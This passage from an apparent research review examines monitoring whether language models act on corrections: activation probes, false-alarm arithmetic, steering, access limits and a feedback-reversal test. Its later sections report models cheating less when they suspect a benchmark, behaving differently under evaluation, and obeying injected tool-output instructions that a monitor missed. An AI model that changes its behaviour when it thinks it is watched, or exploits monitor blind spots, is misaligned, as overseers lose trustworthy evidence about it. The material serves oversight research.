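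The study's design may explain part of the gap between detecting corruption and predicting failure. The probes learned to detect corruption and gave nearly every corrupted context a high score, which left little variation for predicting the outcome. A probe trained on outcomes might do better. Also, a wrong answer counted as a failure only if the model had solved the clean version of the problem. The models solved 23% to 31% of the clean problems in the standard set-ups, so many of the cases that didn't count as failures were problems they got wrong with or without corruption.

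A probe that detects errors in the context may not work for monitoring corrections. After a correction, the context nearly always contains the model's wrong first answer, so the probe could raise an alarm whether or not the model used the correction. To detect ignored corrections, a probe would need to be trained on conversations labelled by whether the correction took effect.

Goel and colleagues also tried three ways of responding to an alarm. They added a reminder to recheck the work, had the model regenerate the corrupted step, or sampled several continuations and kept the one with the lowest error score. This table gives the results for 65 corrupted problems in Qwen2.5-3B:

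| Response to an alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerating the corrupted step | 21 | 16 |
| Choosing among several continuations | 4 | 1 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing among continuations fixed four wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones. The effect of regenerating a step depended on the error. In Qwen2.5-3B, regenerating fixed seven answers and spoiled one when the error was a wrong unit, but fixed two and spoiled four when the error was a percentage taken from the wrong base. These counts are too small to tell which response is best for which model or error, but they show that acting on every alarm can do nearly as much harm as good.

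### How many alarms would be real

Even a probe trained for the right purpose could produce mostly false alarms if models rarely ignore corrections. Suppose a model receives 1,000 corrections and ignores 5% of them, and a probe has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It catches 45 of the 50 ignored corrections, but it also flags 95 of the 950 that the model used. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are real. In general, if $b$ is the share of corrections ignored, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the share of real alarms is

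$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

With the same probe, it changes greatly with $b$:

| Corrections ignored | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

The last row is close to *Seq@K*, where 22% of revisions addressed none of the feedback. Even at a 5% failure rate, the alarms could be useful to a human reviewer, who would read 140 revisions instead of 1,000 and still see 45 of the 50 failures. Automatic repairs are riskier because each false alarm could lead to an unnecessary change to a good revision.

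Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* The agent often tried to use page elements that didn't exist, and a probe predicted these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along the probe's direction fixed 85% of the errors and broke 7% of the valid actions. It fixed more actions than it broke because 32.6% of the agent's actions were errors. If only 5% had been errors, steering every action would have fixed about 43 per 1,000 and broken about 67. With the same fix and break rates, steering every action breaks more than it fixes when the error rate is below about 7.6%. Steering also lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions.

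A monitor may check an agent many times during one task, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ independent checks as $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the false-alarm rate for a single check. At 5% per check, ten checks produce at least one false alarm in 40% of tasks that should trigger no alarm, and twenty checks do so in 64%.

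Gao also shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work well at a given threshold. One monitor was designed to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Other monitors on the same task had thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, but their false alarm rates on new cases were 19% to 20%.

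Setting a threshold requires data too. To be 95% confident that a monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent cases in which nothing went wrong. Ignored corrections, which are needed to measure the monitor's sensitivity, are scarcer. If a model ignores 5% of corrections, the operator would have to label 1,000 corrections to find about 50 that were ignored.

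### The cost of activation monitors and who can run them

Running a probe takes little time or storage. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports that recording one layer of Qwen2.5-7B added no measurable delay to single requests and 0.067% to batches of eight. The recorded data took up 4 to 41 MiB. These figures leave out the time people spend on alarms, which could easily cost more than the computing. Goel and colleagues estimate that one kind of repair, choosing among several continuations, made inference take roughly ten times as much computing.

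The closest evidence from deployed models is about detecting misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that screen inputs to Google's models for requests such as help with cyberattacks. The probes use much less compute than a second language model would, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. However, probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Every round of correction lengthens the conversation, so a monitor for ignored corrections would probably have the same problem.

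The larger barrier is access, since only someone who can run the model's weights can read its activations. For a closed model, only the developer or an outside evaluator with special permission can do this, while ordinary customers see text and sometimes token probabilities. An auditor with the weights could collect activations later by running a saved transcript through the model. When Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors on activations from a reprocessed transcript, the best of them came within 0.014 AUROC of monitors trained on the original run.

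### Reversing the feedback

An overseer without access to activations can still test whether corrections influence a model. The test starts two copies of a conversation from the same point, gives them different feedback, and checks whether the revisions differ accordingly. In the planet question, one copy would receive "The answer is (B)" and the other "The answer is (C)". Over many runs, the effect of the feedback is

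$$U = P(\text{answer B} \mid \text{feedback names B}) - P(\text{answer B} \mid \text{feedback names C})$$

If the model answers (B) in 60% of runs when the user names B and in 20% when the user names C, then $U$ is 0.4. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error is about 0.06, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A high score isn't always desirable. A model that copies any letter it receives scores 1, and a model scores 0 whether it ignores every correction or always works out the right answer for itself. The overseer therefore also has to check the answers and compare them with those from runs where the model is only asked to try again.

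The result is easier to interpret when the model can't work out the answer for itself. For example, a user could correct a meeting's date to Tuesday in one copy and to Thursday in the other. Both corrections are plausible, so the model has no reason to reject either, and $U$ should be close to 1. For longer work, the overseer could plant two faults and give each copy feedback about a different one. A model that uses the feedback should repair the fault described in its feedback more often than the other.

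When feedback doesn't name an answer, the contrast could be between "That's wrong" and "That's right". This case needs a separate test because feedback that names an answer and feedback that only expresses doubt engage largely different attention heads.

The test measures a tendency over many runs, so it can't show whether a particular revision used its feedback. Like other behavioural tests, it doesn't show where the failure occurs. Corrections about dates don't compete with anything the model learned in training, so a good result there may not carry over to factual disputes. Agents that send messages or change files would need a simulated environment, because the overseer can't run the same real action twice.

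### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

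A model can consider that it might be being tested without changing what it does, so the more relevant figure is the share of audit transcripts in which readings of the model's internal states connected an awareness of being tested to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a review of Anthropic's own audits, gives this share as 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The review points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how far this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

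*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change when they told OpenAI's agents only that they were being evaluated. Telling the agents what the evaluation measured had a large effect, which reversed direction when the stated purpose was false. These findings may be compatible with the Fable 5.2 result, since the line given to that model also hinted at what the benchmark measured. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse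 in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look better.

If a model treats a feedback-reversal test as a check for sycophancy, it might reject every objection, including the correct ones, and its $U$ would be close to 0, as if it had ignored the feedback. If it treats the test as a check for obedience, it might accept every objection and score close to 1. The overseer can reduce this risk by building the test from real conversations, changing only details a user might plausibly correct, and leaving out any statement of purpose. The overseer can then check whether the test is representative by comparing the results with how often the model adopts similar corrections in ordinary use.
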